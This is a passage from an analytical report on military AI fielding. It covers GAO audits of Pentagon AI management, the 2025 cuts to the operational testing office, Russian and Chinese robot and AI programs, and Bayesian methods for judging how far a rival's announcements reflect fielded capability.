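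The recommendation still open is to define which parts of the department are responsible for what in AI. In August 2026 officials estimated they would finish by April 2027, five years after GAO asked for it. Part of the work now falls to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), the office has limited influence over the services' spending because it has no legal authority to certify their budgets.

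The Pentagon also can't fully identify the people who work on AI or the jobs that require AI skills, as GAO found in December 2023. This makes fielding harder, because the Pentagon can't plan for the specialists it needs. The department planned to label those jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish related changes by March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO lists two of its three workforce recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further information.

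Guidance on buying AI has been similarly scattered. Airforce Technology reported an earlier GAO finding that the services and other Pentagon offices had written, or planned to write, their own informal guides. In April 2026, after reviewing 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, GAO recommended that each agency require its officials to collect lessons from them systematically. The Pentagon agreed. Until its officials do this, a service may learn little from another's failed purchase and keep its mistaken expectations of the same technology.

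### The cut to operational testing

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that operational testers try to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, which is different from whether it meets its specifications. They are therefore among the people best placed to notice when a force misunderstands its own equipment.

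Hegseth explained his cuts to the Pentagon's testing office in a May 2025 Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require, and that this work was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within seven days, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

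The size of this cut depends on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous civilian staff at 82, GAO's figure was 89, and Military Times later reported 126 authorized positions. The reduction to 30 was therefore a cut of 63, 66 or 76 percent.

Hegseth defended the general approach that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because a drone stuck in testing protects nobody. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that former defense officials agreed the cut could speed up fielding but warned that it could remove critical independent oversight. But a unit with a poorly tested drone doesn't know when the drone will fail, so some of the acquisition risk becomes operational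 risk.

*Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Democrats Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that there was no evidence the Pentagon had assessed the effects of the cut to its testing office. In August 2026 they were still asking for the analysis behind the cut and the savings figure, according to a letter from Warren's office. Congress had also ordered the testing office to report on the effects within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but as of May 2026 the office had not.

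GAO found that ending contractor support had already disrupted the testers' access to test data for about two months, and that the loss of secure workspace had made it harder to oversee classified programs. The reorganization eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Staff also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can disable drones.

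The office did build up new units for cyber and space, and some of the 92 programs that left its oversight list were canceled or had finished testing. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it found no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is less likely to find one.

By the end of August 2026, readers needed a Defense Department access card to see the office's public reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a plausible reason to limit what new reports reveal, but a weaker one for removing old reports, which rivals have had years to copy. POGO found that the files were still on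 the same website on August 17, without links to them, and posted its own links. The removal has probably inconvenienced American journalists and researchers more than any foreign intelligence service.

### Underrating AI after early failures

A force can also underestimate its own systems. The special operators who disconnected Maven's first detector had good reason to, but anyone who still judged Maven by that experience in 2024 would have badly underrated it. A soldier's opinion of software may be out of date after the next update, unlike an opinion of a rifle, which can stay accurate for years.

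Suppose Heron found 40 percent of vehicles in its first test and finds 80 percent after retraining. If each of the 420 available drones flies over one vehicle, a planner who knows how many drones there are but has only the old test result would expect 168 detections, when the drones would actually make 336. The army might then keep sending soldiers on dangerous scouting trips that the drones could make, or pay for a second system it doesn't need.

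Underrating a drone can be harder to discover than overrating it. People find out that they overrated a drone when they rely on it and it fails, but if they leave it in its container, they get no evidence that they were wrong.

Some FCS officials thought that skepticism had helped end their program. They described a "death spiral" in which critical audits led Congress to cut funds, the cuts caused setbacks, and the setbacks led to harsher audits. Congress did cut $823 million from the program's requests over three years, which must have hurt it. But the Army had started development before analyzing whether most of the requirements were technically feasible, so the auditors had real problems to find.

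The failure of Future Combat Systems (FCS) did not discredit all of its ideas. RAND judged that the Army's intent had been largely correct, and praised its attempt to design equipment for a whole brigade instead of one vehicle at a time. An army would have been wrong to give up on networks because FCS failed.

### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to keep a separate, dated count for each stage. Heron's record would show 3,000 announced, 600 fielded and 420 available, and anyone planning for a war this month would have to use the figure of 420. Units would have to spend time keeping the count accurate, and officials would be recording a number that critics could use against them. Because the details would also be valuable to an enemy, the army could classify them, provided that every planner who depends on Heron can see them.

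Testers who don't answer to the program's managers cost more, but the delay they can cause matters more than the money. The $300 million that Hegseth expected to save each year is 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion defense budget proposed for 2027. Testers who get blamed for bad weapons but not for late ones have a reason to keep asking for another test. Involving them early helps, because engineers can fix problems more easily before production starts. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely failed to reflect this practice. According to the lawmakers' August 2026 letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of the audit's 13 recommendations.

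Formal independence isn't enough, however. FCS had independent review teams, but program officials told RAND that the teams often lacked the expertise to judge the technology or the standing to influence decisions. Many members also had ties to the program.

Some exercises should allow only fielded systems. Heron's players would get 420 drones, operated by the crews who have them now, and would do without the retired helicopters. Officers who train only with today's equipment may be slow to learn tomorrow's, so the army also needs games with future equipment. That means paying for both kinds and keeping the results apart. A game with 3,000 drones can help the army decide what to buy, but shouldn't influence its judgment of whether it could win a war this year.

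Finally, officials can write down forecasts and score them later. Suppose that when Heron reached its deadline, its manager gave a 90 percent chance that units would have at least 1,200 drones a year later, and a tester gave a 30 percent chance. Units have 600, so it didn't happen. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better:

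- Manager: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- Tester: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, but 20 or 30 would give headquarters a good idea of whose estimates to trust. Collecting that many takes years, and someone has to keep the records after the forecasters have moved to other jobs. It also works only if a manager who expects to miss a target can write "10 percent" without superiors treating it as a lack of commitment.

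## Estimating a rival's AI forces from what it announces

An army that wants to know how many of its own drones can fly can ask the units that have them. A rival's units won't answer, so analysts have to start from what the rival announces and look for outside signs of what happened next. The work has four steps:

1. Collect the rival's stated goals, as close to the original wording as possible, and rewrite each one as a claim that could turn out to be false.
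2. Decide who each statement was for. Officials have more reason to exaggerate to a parade crowd than to a company that has to build the product.
3. Look for evidence at every stage after the announcement.
4. Report a range and a level of confidence.

The third step takes most of the time, and every kind of evidence can mislead:

| Stage | What an outsider might find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
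| Contracts | Award notices, company accounts | Secret contracts are missing, and many public ones pay only for studies |
| Factories | New buildings, hiring, imports of parts | The plant may make something else |
| Units | Unit names, new job titles, training courses | The one unit that appears on television may be the only one |
| Exercises | Footage, dates, the units taking part | Organizers can stage the result |
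| Maintenance | Orders for spares, repair manuals | Officers can forge records |
| Complaints | Articles by the rival's own officers | The fault may be fixed by the time outsiders read about it |

Confidence in an estimate is separate from the probability it gives. An analyst could put a program's chances of being fielded at 50 percent after years of good evidence, or because there is no evidence at all. In the second case, one new photograph might change the estimate completely, and readers need to know that.

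### How little an announcement proves

Suppose a rival announces an AI program. The program is real if working equipment will reach trained units roughly as described, and hollow if it won't. Before the announcement, an analyst thought the program was equally likely to be real or hollow. Suppose also that this rival announces 90 percent of its real programs and 60 percent of its hollow ones.

Out of 100 real and 100 hollow programs, the rival would announce 90 and 60. So 90 of the 150 announced programs are real, or 60 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

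P(real, given the announcement) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

The announcement has moved the estimate only from 50 to 60 percent, because hollow programs produce announcements too. The strength of any evidence depends on how much more often it turns up for real programs than for hollow ones. Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which is weak. With other invented but plausible figures, some later evidence would do much more:

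| New evidence | If real | If hollow | Ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model appears in a parade | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 68% |
| A production contract becomes public | 60% | 30% | 2 | 75% |
| An ordinary unit trains with it for months | 60% | 10% | 6 | 90% |
| Soldiers complain in print about its spare parts | 30% | 2% | 15 | 96% |
| A thorough search finds no ordinary unit training with it | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 40% |

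Complaints about a product, such as a shortage of spare parts for a drone, are strong evidence that it exists, even if they also suggest that its quality is poor.

Each row starts again from 60 percent. Multiplying all the ratios together would exaggerate the result, because a program that has equipped a unit will usually have a contract too. The problem is worse with repeated announcements. Treating three as independent would raise the estimate to 77 percent, but it should stay at 60 if the second and third only repeat the first.

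The figures also depend on which programs the rival tends to announce. If a secretive government announced only 30 percent of its real programs but 60 percent of its hollow ones, an announcement would lower the estimated probability that a program is real to 33 percent.

### Russia's 30 percent

The best-known Russian goal for military robots was to have them make up 30 percent of combat power by 2025. An early English version appears in *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a January post on the blog The Dragon's Tales. It says that in ten years "about 30 percent of the Russian combat power" would "consist of remotely-controlled and robotic platforms", and that this was the goal of a research program approved by the "Military Industrial Committee", presumably the Russian government's Military-Industrial Commission. A Russian original has proved hard to find,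 so it isn't clear exactly what anyone in Moscow committed to. Ten years from January 2016 is 2026, not 2025, which suggests that the text dates from 2015.

The wording of Russia's goal doesn't require any AI, because a vehicle that a soldier steers by remote control would count. It also doesn't define "combat power", which could mean a share of vehicles, firepower or missions. Whether Russia met the goal depends on which meaning is used.

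Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) describes Russian military robots before 2022 as largely propaganda to project the image of an "army of the future". Most designs for remote-controlled tanks never got beyond concepts, and the few prototypes never saw combat. A Ukrainian newspaper is not a neutral source on the Russian army, but Russia's record in Syria supports this account. European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024) found no significant Russian use of combat or supply robots there, only trials of several types.

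The most famous of these trials involved the Uran-9, a 12-ton tracked robot with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles. Russia unveiled it in September 2016 and sent it to Syria the following May, according to Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018). In April 2018 A.P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at a Defense Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference at a naval academy in St. Petersburg, as Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports. They were dismal:

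- Operators were supposed to be able to control the robot from about 2,800 meters away, according to Task & Purpose, but managed only 300 to 500 meters among buildings. (Army Recognition gives 33 to 54 meters, which is probably an error.)
- They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The gun had trouble firing, and the robot couldn't fire while moving.

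UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, quotes Anisimov's conclusion that the Uran-9 was "not capable of performing the assigned tasks". His account deserves a lot of weight because he worked for the ministry buying the robot and was speaking to Russian specialists, so he had little reason to invent faults. It also confirms that the Uran-9 was more than a parade model, since someone had taken it to a war and timed how long it was out of control.

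### What Russia had by the deadline

The robots that reached Russian units in large numbers were much simpler. The most common is the Kuryer, a small tracked vehicle that carries up to 200 kilograms. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* reports that at least 50 were in the combat zone by late 2024. The Kuryer's reported control range is 3 to 10 kilometers, but it may be shorter among buildings, as the Uran-9's was.

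Russian Defense Minister Andrei Belousov said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received "several hundred" ground robots in 2024 and that about ten times as many were planned for 2025. If "several hundred" means 300 to 900, the plan was for 3,000 to 9,000. The plan doesn't show how many robots reached the field, but Ukraine's count of Russian losses provides some evidence. In May 2026 Ukraine began listing destroyed Russian ground robots separately, starting with a count of 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press. Armies often overcount the enemy's losses, and some of those robots may have arrived in 2026. Still, Ukraine could hardly have destroyed close to that many if Russia had kept the robots in warehouses.

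A reasonable estimate, held with low to moderate confidence, is that Russian forces had received between 2,000 and 8,000 ground robots by the end of 2025. The low end assumes that factories fell far short of the plan. The evidence is better that units could use unmanned systems in general. CSIS (2026) describes private Russian drone schools that constantly update their courses, let operators test new models during training, and give engineers feedback from that experience. Such schools would be of little use if few drones had reached the troops.

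Whether Russia reached 30 percent depends on the reading:

| Reading of "30 percent of combat power" | Likely result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ground robots as a share of the army's fighting strength | Missed by a wide margin |
| Systems that fight without a person steering them | Missed by a wide margin |
| Share of fire missions that involve unmanned systems | Probably passed |

A few thousand small vehicles are a minor part of an army with hundreds of thousands of soldiers at war, and people on both sides still steer most drones by hand. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia applies AI selectively, where it helps on the battlefield, and treats more ambitious uses as experimental. The last row rests on Belousov's September 2025 remark, reported by China Daily (2025), linking unmanned systems to up to 80 percent of fire missions.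 He may have included strikes in which a drone only found the target for artillery. Even if the true figure were half that, it would be above 30 percent.

An analyst who took the goal literally in 2016 would have expected robot tanks, but dismissing it after Syria would have left an analyst unprepared for the drones.

### China's goals for 2027 and after

China's announcements are harder to check because they contain dates but almost no quantities. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernization in three stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers, and informatization means connecting them and collecting their data. *Intelligentization* means using AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and automate weapons.

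The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), translates China's public goals for the PLA. By 2027 the PLA is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", by 2035 to have basically completed its modernization, and by 2049 to be "world-class". The 2027 goal specifies no system, number, user or conditions, and the PLA could hardly fail to meet it because it requires only acceleration.

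The Pentagon is much more specific, saying that Chinese leaders expect the PLA to be able to win a war over Taiwan before 2028. This is an interpretation of internal goals that Beijing has not published in full. It may well be right, but analysts should not record it as a Chinese announcement.

The audience affects what Chinese sources leave out. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and news media, published between January 2024 and July 2025. It notes that news coverage tends to follow the party's line and may omit awkward weaknesses, while technical journals discuss problems more openly. Before the September 2025 military parade in Beijing, state media praised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. One such article gave three examples,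 of which only the first, unmanned combat systems, has much to do with fighting. The other two were simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for tracking equipment.

### What the contracts show

The best public evidence on what the PLA is buying comes from Georgetown University's CSET, whose researchers have collected Chinese procurement notices for several years.

| Study | Sample | Period |
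|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* | 343 award notices | April to November 2020 |
| *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* | 2,857 award notices | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| *China's Military AI Wish List* | Over 9,000 requests for proposals | January 2023 to December 2024 |

In the earliest study, CSET judged that the PLA spent roughly as much on AI as the American military did, but could not tell how this spending would alter the balance of power. The number of notices per month nearly tripled between the two award studies, from about 43 to 119. That is a poor measure of growth because the older sample included purchases by state-owned defense companies, according to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* page, while the newer study counted only the PLA's purchases.

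McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and a language model to find AI-related contract awards, and checked a subset by hand. Of the 1,560 winners, 338 won at least two contracts, and nearly three-quarters of those were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned companies still won the most valuable work, averaging about $747,000 a contract against $170,000 for these newer suppliers. Awards between May and December rose 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent), from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

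The 2,090 notices that included a value totaled only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, nearly $1.3 billion, is more than twice that total. But a ceiling is only a limit on spending, Chinese engineers may cost less, and the study excludes everything classified. McFaul and colleagues write that their figures almost certainly understate what China's defense sector buys. They also define AI broadly enough to include virtual reality, data collection and drone simulators, so not all of the public total is for software that helps forces fight.

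Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, looked at an earlier stage, when the PLA asks companies for bids. The PLA wanted tools to detect ships and submarines, fuse data from many sensors, suggest targets, predict unrest abroad and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. None of the projects was for a major weapon, and many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

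A request from the PLA is good evidence that it wants a capability, but weak evidence that it already has it. Replicator's managers also wanted to coordinate large groups of drones, but found that this became much harder at around 30. Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't establish whether any proposal led to a working system. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, so outsiders can't easily check how they were interpreted.

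The 2,857 awards can't be divided by the 9,000 requests to get a success rate of about a third, because the two collections don't match up. Award notices are missing for part of early 2023, and some winning bids may never become public. A signed contract also doesn't mean that a program succeeded.

### What Chinese officers write about their own forces

In 2024 CSET reviewed 59 articles that Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI.

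The newer articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed contain more specific complaints. Writers say the PLA lacks real-world data for training its models, especially underwater and in complicated air combat, and has not fought a war in decades that could supply it. They also fear that enemies will feed the software false signals and that commanders will stop considering options the software doesn't suggest.

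The PLA has long used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Software that suggests several courses of action is of limited help to officers who can't choose between them.

Wang and colleagues found many accounts of PLA units using AI for logistics records, education and simulated training. Their most useful finding is that they saw only conceptual discussion, and no concrete use, of AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of unmanned systems. The PLA would have good reason to hide such uses, and the researchers could read only the abstracts of many articles, so the lack of evidence should lower an estimate of these uses somewhat, but not to zero.

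Corruption could make the later stages look better than they are. Li Shangfu, who had run the department that buys the PLA's weapons, lost his post as defense minister in October 2023, probably because of corruption in weapons procurement, according to the Department of Defense report. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) lists ways corruption could weaken the PLA in a war, including defective equipment, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records.

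Forged records are a problem for foreign analysts, who may treat a stolen maintenance log as their best evidence, but they are a bigger problem for Beijing. If a brigade falsely reports that its AI-equipped drones work, Chinese leaders may overestimate their own forces. An intercepted conversation in which those leaders sound confident would then be weak evidence that the drones work.

### The Pentagon's latest report

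A change of tone between two editions of the Pentagon's annual report on China may reflect a change in Washington rather than in China. The report goes to Congress, which pays for the forces meant to counter China, so the Pentagon may have a reason to stress the threat. Yet the December 2025 edition dropped some of the alarm of recent years and highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

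The Pentagon report describes steady progress toward the 2027 goals. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, summarizes its theme as simultaneous disruption and progress, since the purges have not stopped modernization. The Pentagon also found that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2025). That finding concerns models from China's companies and universities, which the PLA still has to turn into something a brigade can use.

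Even its count of satellites, which outsiders can track, needs careful reading. The report lists more than 359 Chinese intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) satellites in January 2024 and 67 launches during that year, which would make about 426. Elsewhere it gives a total of more than 500. The gap of 70 or more may come from definitions, because the lower total is for "ISR" satellites and the higher one is for "ISR-capable" satellites. A count of "AI-enabled" units could vary far more with the definition used.

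### Whether outsiders overrate or underrate Chinese military AI

Those who think outsiders overrate the PLA can point to doubts about how well it can use its equipment. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, accepts that the PLA has impressive weapons but considers its ability to turn them into combat power "far from proven". Jones and colleagues, who interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other places that deal with the PLA, argue that most analysis dwells on its strengths. They expect that in a war it would struggle with targets it hadn't planned for. Finding such targets is one of the main jobs armed forces want AI to do, so this expected weakness suggests that the PLA's AI tools for this are not yet widely used, or not yet good enough.

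Outsiders may underrate the PLA's AI, partly because their evidence is old. The contract studies end in December 2024 and the review of journals in July 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Anyone who judged Maven by its first two years would have missed what it became. According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers think Beijing is betting on many quick, cheap experiments whose gains add up over time. If each costs $250,000, the PLA can afford many failures. It can also draw on China's huge commercial drone industry.

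Evidence for some uses already looks fairly solid. Recorded Future (2025), a security company whose wording reflects its level of confidence, judged that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work and had "very likely" adapted foreign and Chinese models for it. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does, though that total covers ships and missiles as well as software.

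The PLA's self-criticism might mean that it is in poor shape, or that it is honest enough to find faults and fix them. A Chinese analyst who read only GAO's audits might conclude that the Pentagon can't field anything.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The evidence for underrating is strongest on what China can build and buy, and the evidence for overrating is strongest on what its units can do under fire. An estimate should keep them apart. These chances are judgments about the end of 2026:

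| Claim | Chance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some PLA units routinely use AI for logistics or training | Over 95% | High |
| PLA intelligence staff use tools built on language models | 85% to 95% | Moderate |
| Most combat brigades opposite Taiwan use AI to help choose targets in ordinary exercises | 10% to 40% | Low |
| Those brigades can direct 50 or more drones as one group under jamming | 3% to 20% | Low |

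The third row is the most important for a war over Taiwan, and one good piece of evidence could change its estimate. Suppose the starting estimate is 20 percent, and officers from several ordinary brigades complain in print that their targeting software keeps mistaking fishing boats for warships. If such complaints are 15 times as likely when the software is in wide use as when it is not, the estimate rises to 79 percent.

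### Four ways to get a rival wrong

An analyst can misjudge a rival by assuming that it resembles the analyst's own side. Maven appealed to the American military largely because it let a small cell do the work of a large staff. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want similar software to make up for a lack of trust in its officers' judgment. If so, a successful program might let a senior headquarters direct more units in detail, and an analyst looking for small, independent targeting cells could miss it.

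The PLA's main operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, involves using AI and a network of sensors to find weak points in an opponent's forces and strike them quickly. The concept describes how the PLA wants to fight. Counting it as an existing capability would be like crediting the United States in 2019 with a network linking every sensor to every shooter, when that was still a goal.

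*Worst-case counting.* An analyst who isn't sure how many drones a rival has, how many work, or how many crews can fly them may choose a high figure for each to be safe. If each figure has a 10 percent chance of being that high, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are is 1 in 1,000. Projecting a trend forward can also inflate a count, as it did with Soviet bombers in the 1950s. By the Pentagon's estimate, China had been adding about 100 nuclear warheads a year since 2020, but the total then stayed in the low 600s. Planners do need to prepare for bad surprises, and they can do so by keeping a worst case separate from the main estimate and giving it its own small probability.

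One failure is a poor reason to dismiss a rival. The Uran-9 was a bad robot tank, but The Insider reports that experience with the Uran robots in Syria informed later designs, including the Kuryer. A failed trial is strong evidence about the version that failed but much weaker evidence about what the same engineers will build next, especially once a war gives them a reason to hurry.

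## How announcements mislead rivals

Governments act on their estimates of a rival's forces, so an announcement can lead a rival into a serious mistake whether or not the rival believes it.

Suppose a rival is thinking of attacking the army that announced Heron, the invented program for 3,000 scout drones. The rival expects a 60 percent chance of winning if the army's units have only 600 drones, and a 40 percent chance if they have all 3,000. It will attack only if it thinks it has a better than even chance. If p is the probability it gives to the army having all 3,000, then:

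estimated chance of winning = 0.60 − 0.20p

| Drones the units have | Rival's belief in the 3,000 | Rival's estimate of its chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80% | 44% | It holds back, but arms itself against 3,000 drones |
| 600 | 30% | 54% | It attacks and will probably win |
| 3,000 | 80% | 44% | It holds back |
| 3,000 | 30% | 54% | It attacks and will probably lose |

In the first row the army has bluffed successfully, perhaps without meaning to. But if the rival buys enough jammers to beat 3,000 Herons, the army's 600 will face a stronger enemy than they would have without the announcement. In the last row the army told the truth, but war broke out anyway. That outcome is more likely when an army has repeatedly missed its targets, because the rival has reason to discount its next claim.

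Announcing a date can also encourage a rival to attack before the weapons arrive. Suppose a rival believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 40 percent chance once the drones arrive next year. It then has a reason to attack now. Real leaders don't calculate this neatly, and one drone program would rarely change the odds of a war by 20 points. But a rival who thinks the drones are coming may still act sooner, even if the same announcement would deter a rival who thinks they are already fielded.

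### Replicator's message to China

The Pentagon wanted China to notice Replicator. Hicks and Sherman write that the team saw deterrence value in publicizing the program's general intent and timetable. While drafting the public guidance, staff consulted intelligence experts about which wording would work best with the PLA, allies and others. They withheld most details so that China couldn't steal the designs or prepare for particular systems. Before naming a company, they also checked its defenses against hackers.

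This policy had a drawback at home, since DIU wanted to name more systems to encourage private investors. It also made the promise harder for China to believe, because China couldn't check on drones it knew nothing about. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon didn't say how many drones it had delivered. Such silence usually suggests a bad result, since officials like to publish good news. It was weaker evidence here because the Pentagon had been secretive from the start, but Chinese analysts could also read in the American press that Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones.

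Three days after Hicks's speech, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, aired a program called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", which showed a hologram of Hicks beside the presenter. It marked the first anniversary with a half-hour program on the initiative's alleged "conspiracy". Hicks and Sherman took the second program as a sign that their words had "touched a nerve". They also report that Chinese reactions called Replicator "wishful thinking", "impossible to achieve" and "a fantasy", but their footnote for these phrases cites Hicks's own August 2024 speech rather than a Chinese publication.

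None of this reveals much about what Chinese planners believe. According to *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the Berlin research institute SWP, Chinese media reports are above all a way of communicating with or for the party leadership. A government might mock Replicator because it thought the program was hollow, or because it was worried and wanted to reassure its own public or discourage Taiwan's. Mockery is about equally likely in both cases, so it should hardly change an analyst's estimate of which is true. The broadcasts do show that Chinese broadcasters were paying attention to Replicator, but not that anyone feared it.

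Some Chinese commentary was confident. MEMRI's *Prominent Chinese Journalist Hu Xijin* (2024) records Hu, the former editor of the state-run Global Times, claiming that China would win a drone war because its drones are cheaper and better. Analysts quoted in Lau's *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade* thought Replicator resembled China's own work. A Chinese planner could therefore fully believe Hicks's promise and still expect China to have more drones.

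Specialist writing is better evidence. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, examines Chinese views of Replicator and of "Hellscape", the American idea of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman said Hellscape's advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". But many Chinese military experts took both efforts seriously and respected the idea of using many cheap drones. Some suspected a ploy to weaken Beijing's resolve and draw it into expensive countermeasures. They suggested ship-mounted lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines.

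Easton found defense-industry professionals much less dismissive than senior officials. These specialists have more reason than a spokesman to be accurate, but they may not be neutral, since people who might build a ship-mounted laser gain from a threat that requires one. Easton concludes that the authorities probably find the ideas disquieting but aren't convinced that the Americans have carried them out.

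If that is right, the announcement may have served the United States poorly, because it gave China years to prepare but left it doubting that the drones exist. However, the proposed countermeasures are not yet programs, and China had other reasons to want them. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a review of Chinese writings from 2020 to 2024, finds that recent wars have drawn more Chinese attention to drones, and that China studies other militaries' swarms partly to learn how to stop them. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Rethinking Denial* discusses Chinese laser weapons alongside Replicator, but a laser useful against Replicator would be useful against any cheap drone.

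*Taming the Hegemon* (Wuthnow, 2025) finds that PLA analysts have assumed for decades that American forces would intervene in a war over Taiwan, even while they saw American power declining. Replicator therefore didn't need to persuade Chinese officers that the United States would fight, but it could change their estimate of how well American forces would do. Showing that the program deterred China would require evidence of a changed decision, such as an internal document recommending delay because of the drones, and no such document is public.

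### Chinese readings of JADC2

Chinese officers wrote about the ideas behind JADC2 early and quite accurately. *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (Solen, 2020) examines articles from two PLA newspapers, mostly from 2017 to 2020, and one episode of a military television program. These sources discussed Joint All-Domain Operations (the way of fighting that JADC2 is meant to support) and two earlier versions of it.

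None of them attacked the logic of the concept, but most doubted that the Americans could carry it out. In 2017 Mu Xiaoming, an instructor at a PLA institute, accused the US Army of promoting the concept to get more money, and predicted that the services would struggle to combine their separate ways of buying equipment. The television program predicted trouble connecting systems from different contractors and doubted that allies would host the Army's new units. In 2020 two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences also cited limited bandwidth and the difficulty of telling true information from false.

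Several of these predictions came true, judging by GAO's 2023 review of JADC2. But a Chinese planner who still relied on the 2020 articles in 2026 would have missed the Maven Smart System's spread to every combatant command.

None of the sources discussed how to counter the American concept. Solen suggests that their authors may not have considered it much of a threat, although any such discussion could also have been secret. One article, however, cited unnamed analysts who were astonished at the concept's progress and expected it to challenge China's security eventually.

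In 2021 the PLA set out its own concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which also uses AI and linked sensors to find targets. C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023) reported that American officials thought a need to counter JADC2 was driving it. The official quoted in the article described the concept's purpose but didn't say that JADC2 had prompted it.

The dates suggest older roots:

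| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Xi Jinping orders the PLA's army to move from regional defense to "all-domain operations" |
| October 2016 | The first American document on Multi-Domain Battle appears, and over 400 PLA participants attend a seminar on all-domain operations |
| October 2017 | Xi calls for an "all-domain operations capability" |
| July 2019 | The Pentagon sets broad goals for JADC2 |
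| 2021 | The PLA sets out Multi-Domain Precision Warfare |

The 2017 entry comes from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, NIDS (2022). *Multi Domain Operations in System Centric Warfare* (Kim, 2026) presents the 2021 concept as a way to carry out "systems destruction warfare", the PLA's idea of winning by breaking the networks that hold an enemy's forces together. JADC2 can't have inspired goals that Xi set before it existed, but it could have influenced the 2021 version, and participants at the 2016 seminar did discuss foreign military theory. Most likely, China was already working on the problem and borrowed from the American approach.

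When each side describes the other's program as a response to its own, both have a reason to hurry. In January 2023, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that, according to American media, US defense officials wanted to speed up JADC2 because China was pursuing its own version. Neither program was close to complete at the time.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

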